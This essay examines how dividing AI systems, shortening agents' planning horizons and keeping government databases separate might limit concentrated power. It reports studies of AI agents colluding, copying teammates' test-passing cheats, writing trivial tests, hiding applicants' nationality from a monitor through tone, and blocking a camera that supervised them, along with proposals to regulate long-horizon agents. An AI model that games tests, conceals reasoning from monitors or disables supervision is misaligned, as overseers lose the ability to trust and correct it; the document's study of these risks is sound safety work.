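If the parts of a divided system could secretly work together against their users, division would offer little protection from the AI itself. Drexler thought that differences in the systems' design, knowledge and goals would make such collusion very unlikely. To deceive people, the systems would all have to settle on the same deception, and one honest answer could expose it.

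Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are less confident. They list narrow knowledge, a small range of actions and a short planning horizon as ways to make agents safer, but they warn that narrow systems may collude. AI systems can exchange information very quickly and run many copies of themselves. They propose checking agents' proposed actions with another AI that has no goals of its own and only estimates the probability of harm, so that the system could block actions that were too risky.

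The evidence so far is mixed. In the simulated markets that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, no model colluded unless its instructions encouraged it to. When encouraged, some models colluded in almost every market while others consistently refused, which supports Drexler's advice to mix different systems. However, the evaluation group METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated and acted together in the July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

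Mixing models can also reduce performance. Kim and colleagues tested 13 team combinations on web research. Teams with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse with mixed models than with the strong model alone, while teams that debated as equals did 2 points better. Many of the mixtures combined strong models with weak ones, so combining equally good models from different developers may reduce performance less.

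### How cheating spreads without a plot

Drexler and Bengio were mainly concerned with systems that cooperate to deceive people, but agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without planning to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models, mostly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was wrong, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

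When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of everyone's previous submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. The increase came from one added sentence, which told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. In later rounds, 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

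A safeguard that relies on several agents refusing separately is much weaker if seeing another agent's cheat accepted makes agents more likely to cheat. Suppose a fraud succeeds only if four agents all cheat. If each cheats independently with probability 0.33, the chance of success is 0.33⁴, or about 1 percent. If the other three see the first agent's cheat accepted and then each cheat with probability 0.94, the chance is 0.33 × 0.94³, or about 27 percent.

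Rejecting cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance may act as permission, and that the record also shows agents a method that gets past the test. The record still shows that method when the cheat is rejected. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

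Warnings worked if they came early. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat before it was marked as accepted in the record, 20 percent of agents cheated, compared with 82 percent when the same warning came afterward.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents saw no label showing whether the system had accepted a submission. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 percent of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later, or to 12 percent if honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheat does not always spread.

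Two kinds of separation did help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap shrank to 39 percent against 32. Passing on a short summary instead of the full history loses useful context, but here it also removed most of the increase in cheating.

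The other was a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. One such agent in a team might stop cheating from spreading. But it would be unwise to rely on a particular company's models for this, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

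These experiments don't refute Drexler. Most of the teams met almost none of his conditions, because they were made up of copies of one model that read the same record and tried to pass the same test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. But many companies will run agents this way, because using one model and one shared record is cheap and convenient.

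### Separating the checkers from the workers

Complete isolation can make teams of agents less accurate. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, independent teams made 4.6 percent more factual errors than single agents because nobody checked their work, while teams with a coordinator or a debate made 22.7 percent fewer. The evidence favours giving agents separate parts of a job, letting them share only work that has passed a hidden or independent check, starting fresh agents from short notes, and using a reviewer built on a different model.

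The reviewer needs the power to stop the work, as the malicious package showed. Automatic rules work better than relying on agents to be vigilant. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' sealed-bid auctions, for example, dishonest buyers lost because the system gave the item to the highest authorised bid.

One owner can both set all of this up and remove it. A coordinator that sees every result improves accuracy, but it also gives whoever runs it a view of the whole project and control over what counts as acceptable. In Vaid's experiments, a sentence about acceptance and a label in a file were enough to change what most agents did, and the owner of a real system writes both. An owner who wanted agents to break a rule might not have to order it, because accepting the first violation could be enough.

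Limiting the owner therefore requires someone else to control at least one essential part, and the final check is the easiest part to hand over. If ten companies each supplied one agent and all dealt directly with one another, they would have to manage 45 boundaries, and requests could be forgotten or secrets leaked at each one. If one company ran all ten agents and an outside body controlled the final check, there would be only one boundary. The company would keep nearly all the benefits of running the agents together, but it could no longer approve its own work.

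## Shortening an agent's planning horizon

An outside check catches bad work only after an agent has done it. Developers could also give agents less reason to do bad work by training them to pursue only near-term results. An agent with a short planning horizon should have little use for money, influence or a way to prevent its own shutdown, because the benefits mostly come later. But its owner may still want power, and can use the agent's short-term work to carry out a plan that takes years.

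### Why distant rewards favour power

Power helps with almost any goal. An agent can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off, and money and information make most tasks easier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls aims like staying switched on and gaining money or information "convergent instrumental goals", because they are useful for a wide range of final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) suggests that many, perhaps all, of these instrumental goals are forms of power.

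Gaining power usually costs something now and pays off later. Consider again the grocer's stock-ordering agent. Suppose that threatening to drop a supplier would disrupt deliveries and cost the shop $5,000 this week, but would then win a discount worth $1,000 every week afterwards. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and so makes the behaviour that led to them more likely. It typically multiplies a reward k weeks away by γᵏ, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. The threat is then worth

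−5,000 + 1,000 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = −5,000 + 1,000γ/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.95, this comes to +14,000 and training favours the threat. If γ is 0.5, it comes to −4,000 and training discourages it. The break-even point is γ = 5/6. Similar arithmetic applies to an agent that could hoard money or copy itself to another computer, since both take effort now and help only later.

A short horizon removes only the incentives that lie beyond it. If the supplier would give in on the day of the threat, even an agent with γ = 0 would gain by making it.

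Philosophers also disagree about how strong the general argument is. Gallow doubts that power is a convergent goal, and Thorstad argues that the mathematical theorems about power-seeking do not support fears of catastrophe. Tarsney accepts that these theorems rely on narrow assumptions, such as an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards, though that assumption is less of a problem here because it describes ordinary reinforcement learning. In a more general analysis, he finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but shows that one sometimes has to know what an agent wants to tell which of its options gives it more power. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, so a horizon limit would matter most for very capable agents.

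### Approval in place of foresight

An agent that counted only this week's results would never defrost the freezer, because the savings come next month. *MONA*, a January 2025 paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way around this problem. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, judges how useful each action looks for the future, and the agent receives that judgment as an immediate reward.

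Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour with the highest expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward for the step at time t. MONA looks for the action with the highest value of

rₜ + aₜ

where aₜ is the overseer's approval of that action. If the grocer thinks that defrosting the freezer will save $300, he can add 300 to the agent's score today. If he dislikes threats and gives them no approval, threatening the supplier scores −5,000 and the agent learns not to do it.

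Ordinary training and MONA can both produce agents that act with foresight. Ordinary training can find a long plan by trial and error, even if nobody understands why it works. Under MONA, an agent has reason to learn a plan only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this in a simplified causal model, where the MONA agent can gain at each step by influencing the current result and approval, but not by influencing later ones.

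### What the two kinds of agent learned

The researchers tested for "multi-step reward hacking", in which several steps together earn a high reward in a way the designers would not want. They gave the same supervision to agents trained ordinarily and agents trained with MONA, but later rewards shaped what an agent learned to do in earlier steps only under ordinary training.

In the coding test, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the test cases for correctness but not coverage, so the agent could make its second step easy by writing trivial tests. The ordinary agent was doing this after about 500 training steps. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the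 list. Over ten training runs of each kind, the ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests, but the MONA agents did better on independent, high-quality ones.

The loan test looked for hidden discrimination. The agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the summary. The researchers rigged the data so that the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Judging applicants by whether their income exceeded their expenses gave the right answer only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

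The ordinary agent beat that score. A monitor checked every summary for references to nationality and found almost none, with an average penalty below 0.002 out of 1. The agent conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and switching the nationalities did not change its score.

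The researchers also accidentally ran a version that rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. If so, an agent can learn to conceal its reasoning even when nobody punishes it for being open.

The last test, Camera Dropbox, took place on a grid of 16 squares. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and lost a hundredth of a point for every move. A camera ended the game as soon as it saw a box go in, so an honest agent could score only once. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could score twice. The longer the agent's horizon, the more often it learned to block the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final figures from DeepMind's released data for agents that used neural networks:

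| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did as intended | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA training to an agent that always cheated, and the agent learned to do the job properly.

These results are clear, but the problems were very small. The language models took only two steps per task. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated the approval from a perfect solution, so the overseer already knew the best move. None of the tests let an agent acquire money or avoid a shutdown. Blocking the camera comes closest to seeking power, since it disables a form of supervision.

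A further experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected the ordinary agents to take turns winning at very low prices. They tried several ways of signalling to each other but ended up competing normally, as the MONA agents did.

### The performance cost and the lack of a guarantee

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because ordinary training directly optimizes the total. Some of the lost reward would have come from cheating, but the agent can also miss brilliant ideas that its overseer doesn't recognize. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played an excellent move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA agents can still outperform their overseers in some cases. Farquhar and colleagues prove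 that if approval correctly predicts how well the overseer would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the overseer. But they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which could not do enough harm to justify the loss in performance.

Performance could fall much further when approval is imperfect. Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with a simple model trained to imitate it. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may just have needed more training. The lack of cheating is also weak evidence, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

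Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA offers no guarantee. It does not address cheating that takes a single step. In the coding test, an agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, which is how the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated. Developers can divide the work into smaller steps that are easier to check, but they have to judge how much damage an agent could do in a single step. The agent also still gains by misleading the overseer about whether an action is good.

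An agent could also start a longer scheme by accident, if the first step happened to earn reward by itself. The paper includes a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91 points, the maximum, and an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91, so a shorter horizon does not always reduce long-run success. A model might also have picked up long-term aims elsewhere in its training, and MONA would not remove them.

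The method also fails if the overseer relies on results. In one version of the loan test, approval depended on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the agent's summary. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the copy's decisions depended on nationality, even though the summaries didn't state it. For MONA to work, the overseer has to judge whether an action seems wise without waiting to see what it achieves.

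### Proposals to ban or limit long-term agents

Companies can choose whether to use the MONA training method. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science), want a legal ban on some agents that plan over long periods. They point out that an agent built to maximise a reward that people can withhold has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if it gets the chance. They argue that any agent that plans over long periods could have a similar incentive to deceive people and resist their control.

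Testing is unlikely to reveal whether a system would escape human control. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen et al., 2024) explains that it is hard to find out without giving the system an opportunity to escape. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

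The hard part is deciding which agents count. In a passage quoted by Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Cohen and colleagues would cover systems "trained with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". Osogami, a researcher at IBM, notes that the only specific measure they suggest is the computing used in training. A common estimate for language models is

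training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator can use that figure to judge how large the training effort was, but not how far ahead an agent plans. Osogami adds that much of an agent's ability to plan now comes from the computing it uses after training, while it works on a problem.

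Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent can take in a row without a human. If experience shows that every sequence of 49 actions carries very low risk, regulators could allow 50. Developers would have to list the actions their agent can take, state its limit and provide safety evidence from shorter sequences. This would slow the spread of autonomous agents, as he intends. But a good record over 49 actions may be weak evidence that the fiftieth is safe if an agent is behaving well only until it has a chance to do harm. Osogami recognises that an agent could behave harmlessly until a date after its deployment.

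*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and regulating how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal. Limiting persistence comes closest to limiting the planning horizon. Developers would measure these traits from patterns of activity inside the model and adjust them with "agency sliders". Regulators could then require lower settings in sensitive fields and set an absolute ceiling, while insurers could charge more for agents with higher settings. Boddy and Joseph had not tested the sliders when they proposed them.

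### Agents that finish a week's work

Since Cohen and colleagues published their proposal, agents have become far better at long tasks. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, estimates the length of tasks that an AI agent has an even chance of completing, measured by how long they would take a human expert. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours.

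*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. By then, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and the length of tasks that models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. The models were weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

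It is therefore debatable whether today's agents plan "far more effectively than humans", the phrase Cohen and colleagues use for the agents that worry them most. But Cohen and colleagues wanted regulators to act on what a system might be able to do, because they did not expect tests to show the danger in time. By that standard, regulators should not wait for the debate to be settled.

METR's "time horizon" is easy to confuse with a planning horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the measure reflects task difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent might take 90 minutes to fix a fault that would take an engineer eight hours. If its training rewarded nothing beyond the end of the job, its planning horizon would be only 90 minutes, but it would still get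 credit for an eight-hour task. Higher METR scores therefore do not show that agents have acquired long-term aims.

The length of the tasks an agent can complete does show how much work an owner can get from one instruction. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, which is about 670 three-hour tasks or only 50 forty-hour tasks, although many would need more than one attempt. The comparison is rough. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve working with other people.

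### An owner who does the planning

Suppose the grocer wants to drive every other food shop in town out of business within five years. He gives his agent 260 weekly tasks. One week it finds out which rival has the most debt, the next it undercuts that shop's best-selling products, and later it drafts an offer for the shop's lease. The agent receives its reward each Friday for that week's task and doesn't plan any further ahead. After five years, the grocer has no competitors in town and can charge whatever he likes.

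MONA would not stop him, because he can be the overseer. If he values the supplier's future discounts at $19,000 and adds that to the agent's score as approval, the threat is worth 19,000 − 5,000 = $14,000, the same as under ordinary training with γ = 0.95.

Someone who wants to take over a town's food trade doesn't have to work out the strategy himself, even if his agent has a short planning horizon. He can ask the agent to write a five-year plan and reward it for how convincing the plan looks. The short horizon limits planning across steps, but the agent writes the whole plan in one step.

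The grocer does lose any good strategy that he would fail to recognise as good, because his agent will not discover it. Some work is also hard to divide. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. However, a short planning horizon does not require a short memory, so the agent can keep full notes from week to week.

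A horizon limit could even help a powerful owner in one respect. Robot soldiers with no long-term aims of their own would reassure a ruler who feared that an AI army might turn on him.

Osogami's limit on consecutive actions partly addresses this. He would count work that agents pass to one another as a single network of actions. If each of the grocer's tasks took 200 actions, an automatic chain of all 260 would contain 52,000, and a limit of 1,000 would stop it in the fifth or sixth week. But the agent can continue after consulting a human, who can be the grocer himself. If the grocer spends one minute approving each new task, he can approve the whole campaign in less than four and a half hours. Osogami wants careful supervision at these points, which one minute per task would not allow. He also has no solution for agents that contribute to the same result without communicating, so an owner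 might evade the limit by dividing the work among unconnected agents.

Limits on autonomous action could do more to check the power of large organisations. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and the law requires a person to review each agent's planned actions for five minutes a day. The reviews would take about 833 hours a day, or 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers who saw enough of the plan could again refuse to take part, as long as the company could not replace them. MONA does not create these jobs, because approval takes place during training and can come from another AI system.

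A ban like the one Cohen and colleagues propose would bind AI companies' own executives too. An owner could still chain weaker agents together, but would have to supply more of the strategy. The ban would also give officials control over the resources needed to build agents that can plan far ahead. If a government exempted its own armed forces or intelligence agencies, only that government would have such agents, and its rivals would be limited to agents that do short tasks.

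## Separate government databases in the United States

Limits on how far ahead an agent plans are still mostly proposals, but for half a century American law has limited how federal agencies combine personal data. The IRS holds records of what people earn, the Social Security Administration of where they were born, and the immigration authorities of who has applied for citizenship. Each collection is a data silo, which the agency keeps separate from the others and opens only to people who need it for its original purpose.

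The federal government owns all these databases, and since 2025 the president has been trying to join them. They are therefore a good test of how well a limit on data works when a powerful owner wants to remove it.

### The Privacy Act of 1974

In the 1960s, officials proposed a national data centre that would combine many agencies' records in one computer system, probably filed by Social Security number. *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, a federal district court ruling (Sooknanan, 2026), traces the Privacy Act of 1974 to the public outcry over this proposal. Congress was also reacting to the McCarthy and Watergate eras, when officials drew up lists of enemies and spied on activists, according to *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026).

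The Act forbids an agency to disclose a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent. Agencies must also keep their records accurate, and publish a notice and invite comments at least 30 days before putting them to a new use. In 1988 Congress added rules for computer matching, in which agencies compare whole databases. Agencies need a written agreement before they do this, and the 1988 law states that it does not authorise a national data bank or direct links between agencies' systems.

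The rule on consent has twelve exceptions. An agency's own staff can see a record if they need it for their work. Law enforcement bodies can get specified records if their head asks in writing. The widest exception, for "routine use", lets an agency share a record for any purpose compatible with the one it collected the record for, if it has published a notice of that use.

The agency writes the notice itself, so a lot depends on how strictly courts read the word "compatible". Many have required a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the old purpose and the new one. Guidance from the White House budget office in 1987 was much looser and allowed any use that was "necessary and proper". (European law has its own version of the rule, called purpose limitation.)

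### Twenty people and fourteen systems

On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos." It required agency heads, as far as the law allowed, to give designated officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records and to let agencies share and consolidate them. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the Privacy Act still applied. But any official who refused a request for data was now visibly obstructing the president's policy.

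By then the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk launched at the start of Trump's second term, had been inside some agencies' systems for two months. One was the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources department. Cote (2025) noted in *Opinion and Order*, her first ruling against OPM, that the agency's systems hold personal information on tens of millions of past, current and aspiring federal employees.

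Judge Denise Cote issued her main ruling on October 20, 2026. MeriTalk reports that she found OPM had given 20 people associated with DOGE access to at least 14 systems between January 20 and March 6, 2025. Nearly all of these people had administrator permissions, which usually let someone change a system as well as read it.

The government said DOGE needed this access to modernise OPM's technology. Cote found no evidence linking the permissions to anyone's duties. According to Biometric Update's *U.S. judge finds DOGE access to federal personnel data violated privacy law*, OPM's former chief information officer testified that he had granted some access in case people needed it later, although OPM could meet a new request within minutes. His former deputy had worked on modernisation at two agencies without seeing the personal information in their systems. One senior adviser finished his required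 security training more than nine months after his access had ended.

While the newcomers were gaining access, OPM temporarily revoked the access of its own career database administrators, so the people best placed to notice misuse could no longer see the systems. A separate lawsuit over OPM and Treasury data alleges that officials fired staff who protested, according to FedScoop's *Judge rejects move to dismiss case on DOGE access*.

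OPM searched its logs in May and June 2026 and found no evidence that DOGE staff had exported, copied or sent the plaintiffs' personal information outside its systems. That is reassuring, but OPM was investigating itself more than a year after the event. DOGE could also receive data without logging in, since career employees extracted names and email addresses for a new government-wide email service. The known harm is small. Cote found the access itself unlawful, regardless of how anyone used it, and in that respect her ruling is close to the republican idea of domination.

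### From tax returns to immigration enforcement

Schwartz and Trujillo call data sharing with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the next wave. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to give ICE the addresses of certain immigrants under criminal investigation. ICE later requested the addresses of 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS provided roughly 47,000.

Tax records have their own confidentiality statute, with an exception for some criminal investigations. According to Sooknanan, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2026 that people cannot challenge an agreement about how to carry out disclosure that a statute plainly authorises. The separation of tax records was therefore weaker than it looked, because Congress had written the exception into law decades earlier.

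The immigration service has also built an "Interagency Data System", a central store of other agencies' records. It holds millions of Americans' Social Security numbers as well as biometric, tax, employment and medical records, according to Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*.

This kind of sharing can make the original records less complete. An immigrant who thinks a tax return could lead to deportation has a reason not to file one, and if they don't file, the tax service loses the revenue and their address. Keeping databases separate can therefore help the agencies that hold the records as well as the people they describe.

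### How an immigration check became a voter check

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements programme (SAVE) dates from 1986, when Congress wanted a way to check the immigration status of people applying for certain benefits. On March 25, 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security, which runs SAVE, to give election officials a way to check voters' citizenship. A rebuilt version of SAVE went live 58 days later.

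| | SAVE before May 2025 | SAVE after May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People covered | Mainly immigrants and naturalised citizens | Almost anyone with a Social Security number |
| Records searched | Immigration-related records in three departments | The same, plus Social Security's master file |
| What the user enters | An immigration number | Name, date of birth, and all or part of a Social Security number |
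| People per search | One | A whole list |

A state checks its voters by uploading a spreadsheet to SAVE. Homeland Security sends the data to the Social Security Administration, whose computers compare each row with the master file and return a set of codes, including one for citizenship and one for death. If the codes suggest that someone is not a citizen and an immigration number is on file, SAVE searches other federal systems and a person reviews the result. If there is no immigration number, the automatic search stops. The state then has to find the number, which it probably doesn't have, or ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

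Homeland Security also gains data from these searches. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) explains that when a state enters only part of a Social Security number and the search finds a match, the Social Security Administration sends Homeland Security the full number for its own records. A state that checks its whole roll therefore helps the department collect identifying data on citizens who may never have dealt with it.

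Homeland Security did not publish a notice until five months after the launch, when the League of Women Voters and others had already sued, and it made the new system effective the same day. Its internal privacy reviews from the summer of 2025 had described the change as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act.

### Citizens flagged by mistake

The same reviews warned of false results. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and they don't have to report their new status until they need a new card or a benefit. The old record is good enough for paying pensions, but a state that uses it to check voters can mistake a citizen for a noncitizen.

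Texas ran its roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens", or about 15 in every 100,000. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in Travis County, which includes Austin, a quarter of the flagged voters had already proved their citizenship. If the county was typical, at least 680 of the people flagged across Texas were citizens. The number could be higher, because others may have been citizens who had never shown proof.

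Mistakes like these are hard to avoid when a government is looking for something rare. In a hypothetical state with 400,000 naturalised voters and 1,000 noncitizens on its roll, if SAVE flagged every noncitizen and wrongly flagged only one naturalised voter in 200, it would produce 1,000 correct flags and 2,000 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the people who got a letter would be entitled to vote.

Flagged voters get a letter before any removal, and those with a passport at hand can answer it quickly, but Texas gave people only 30 days. Sooknanan's ruling relies on sworn statements from four naturalised Texans. Two kept their registrations by sending in proof, while the other two had theirs cancelled and were still off the roll when they signed their statements. A Virginia voter tried and failed to correct the Social Security record before the state's 2025 election.

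### One search over many databases

The government denies that it is building a "master database". *What Is a Database?*, a July 2026 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, explains that this may not matter much, because agencies can consolidate data without one. MeriTalk's summary of the report describes two main ways to consolidate data. In a warehouse, agencies copy their records into one central store. In a federated system, each agency keeps its own database but lets the others search it.

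A federated system is more secure than a warehouse because it leaves the records spread out instead of giving a hacker one big target. Each agency can also cut off access more easily, since it keeps the only full copy of its records. But the report concludes that a federated system can do much of what a warehouse does, and so raises similar risks to privacy and civil liberties.

In the earlier example of the illegal file, the leader needed four administrators to comply and had a one-in-sixteen chance of success. If all four databases process searches automatically, the leader succeeds every time, even though the records never leave the four buildings. The protection came from needing several people's permission, not from storing the data in separate places.

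SAVE combines both models. The master file stays at the Social Security Administration, but Homeland Security keeps some of what each search returns, and states can download the results for everyone on their list.

SAVE's basic matching does not need AI, because ordinary software can compare two numbers. Most of the matching accuracy comes from the Social Security number. Roughly 12,000 people in the United States share any given birth date. If one person in 10,000 has a particular full name, a search by name and birth date will find about one stranger along with the right person. Adding the last four digits of the Social Security number cuts this to around one stranger in 10,000 searches.

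AI helps most with linking records that have no identifying number in common. It can use an address, an employer and a misspelled surname to judge that the "Bob" in a doctor's letter is the "Roberto" in a tax file. It can also read material that nobody has put into a table, such as case notes and scanned forms, and let officials search in plain English. Biometric Update reports that federal agencies are increasingly using AI, shared data stores and software that matches records belonging to the same person to connect information they used to hold separately.

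The cost of compiling these records could then fall sharply. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to collect and summarise one person's records from four agencies. Files on a million people would keep 83 clerks busy for a year, and some of them would ask what the files were for. If an AI system could compile each file for five cents, all million would cost $50,000. Anthropic has objected to its models being used to assemble profiles of citizens in this way. The files would also contain mistakes, and a fluent summary about the wrong person is harder to spot than a blank field.

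### The case for joining records

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated in 2024 that the government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. Separate databases contribute to these losses, because one agency can keep paying a dead person while another holds the death record.

There is good evidence that linking the right government records reduces improper payments. When the Treasury got temporary access to Social Security's full list of deaths, it prevented or recovered $31 million in improper payments in five months. That is small compared with the estimated losses, but the check costs little. Congress had specifically authorised this link, and the Treasury learned little from it beyond who had died. The Center for Democracy and Technology also accepts that limited, targeted sharing can prevent fraud and spare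 people paperwork.

The evidence for open-ended access is much weaker. Cote's findings undercut the claim that modernisation required it. DOGE's own figures are an unreliable measure of its savings. Government auditors found errors and misrepresentations in its tally of cancelled contracts, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*.

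The states have a reasonable complaint about voting. The State of Texas' *Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2026) points out that federal law requires the state to keep accurate voter lists. The old SAVE was of little use for this, because election offices seldom have voters' immigration numbers and could check only one person at a time. At one minute each, 18 million checks would take 300,000 hours. Keeping the databases separate therefore limited states' ability to check their voter lists, but the benefit of linking the databases depends on how many noncitizens are registered, and noncitizen voting appears to be very rare.

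Congress had already created a narrower link in 1996, when it passed a law setting up a programme, now called E-Verify, to check whether new employees are allowed to work. The law let the Social Security Administration confirm or not confirm that a name and number were valid, but not release anything else, and it forbade using the data for any other purpose. The programme was supposed to last four years, but Congress kept extending it, most recently to September 2026, so even a carefully limited link can be hard to end.

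### What the courts decided

On June 22, 2026, Sooknanan set aside the rebuilt SAVE and the notices describing it. She held that it broke a law protecting Social Security numbers, a protection that dates to the Social Security Board's first regulation, in 1937. She also held that it broke the Privacy Act, because people had given their details to work and claim benefits. Checking voters was not compatible with those purposes, she ruled, and the agencies could not make it compatible by publishing a notice.

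The government appealed. Its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026) argued that no law prevents the government from telling states whether it can verify a voter's citizenship. On September 4 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ruling, partly because the government had raised its central arguments only after losing.

Three weeks later, the Supreme Court voted six to three to suspend it. CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* reports that the majority thought the challengers' claims "likely lack merit". The majority relied on a 1996 immigration law that requires the federal government to answer when states ask about someone's citizenship. Sooknanan had read the same law more narrowly and thought this duty did not override the privacy laws that limit where the answers can come from. Justice Jackson, dissenting,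 objected that the Court was ruling without full briefing or argument on provisions it had never interpreted.

The suspension lasts until the appeal is over and the Supreme Court has finished with the case, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). No court has made a final ruling on whether the rebuilt SAVE is legal, but six justices have signalled that they expect it to survive. The suspension's immediate effect was small because federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election. That protection lapsed after the November 3 election.

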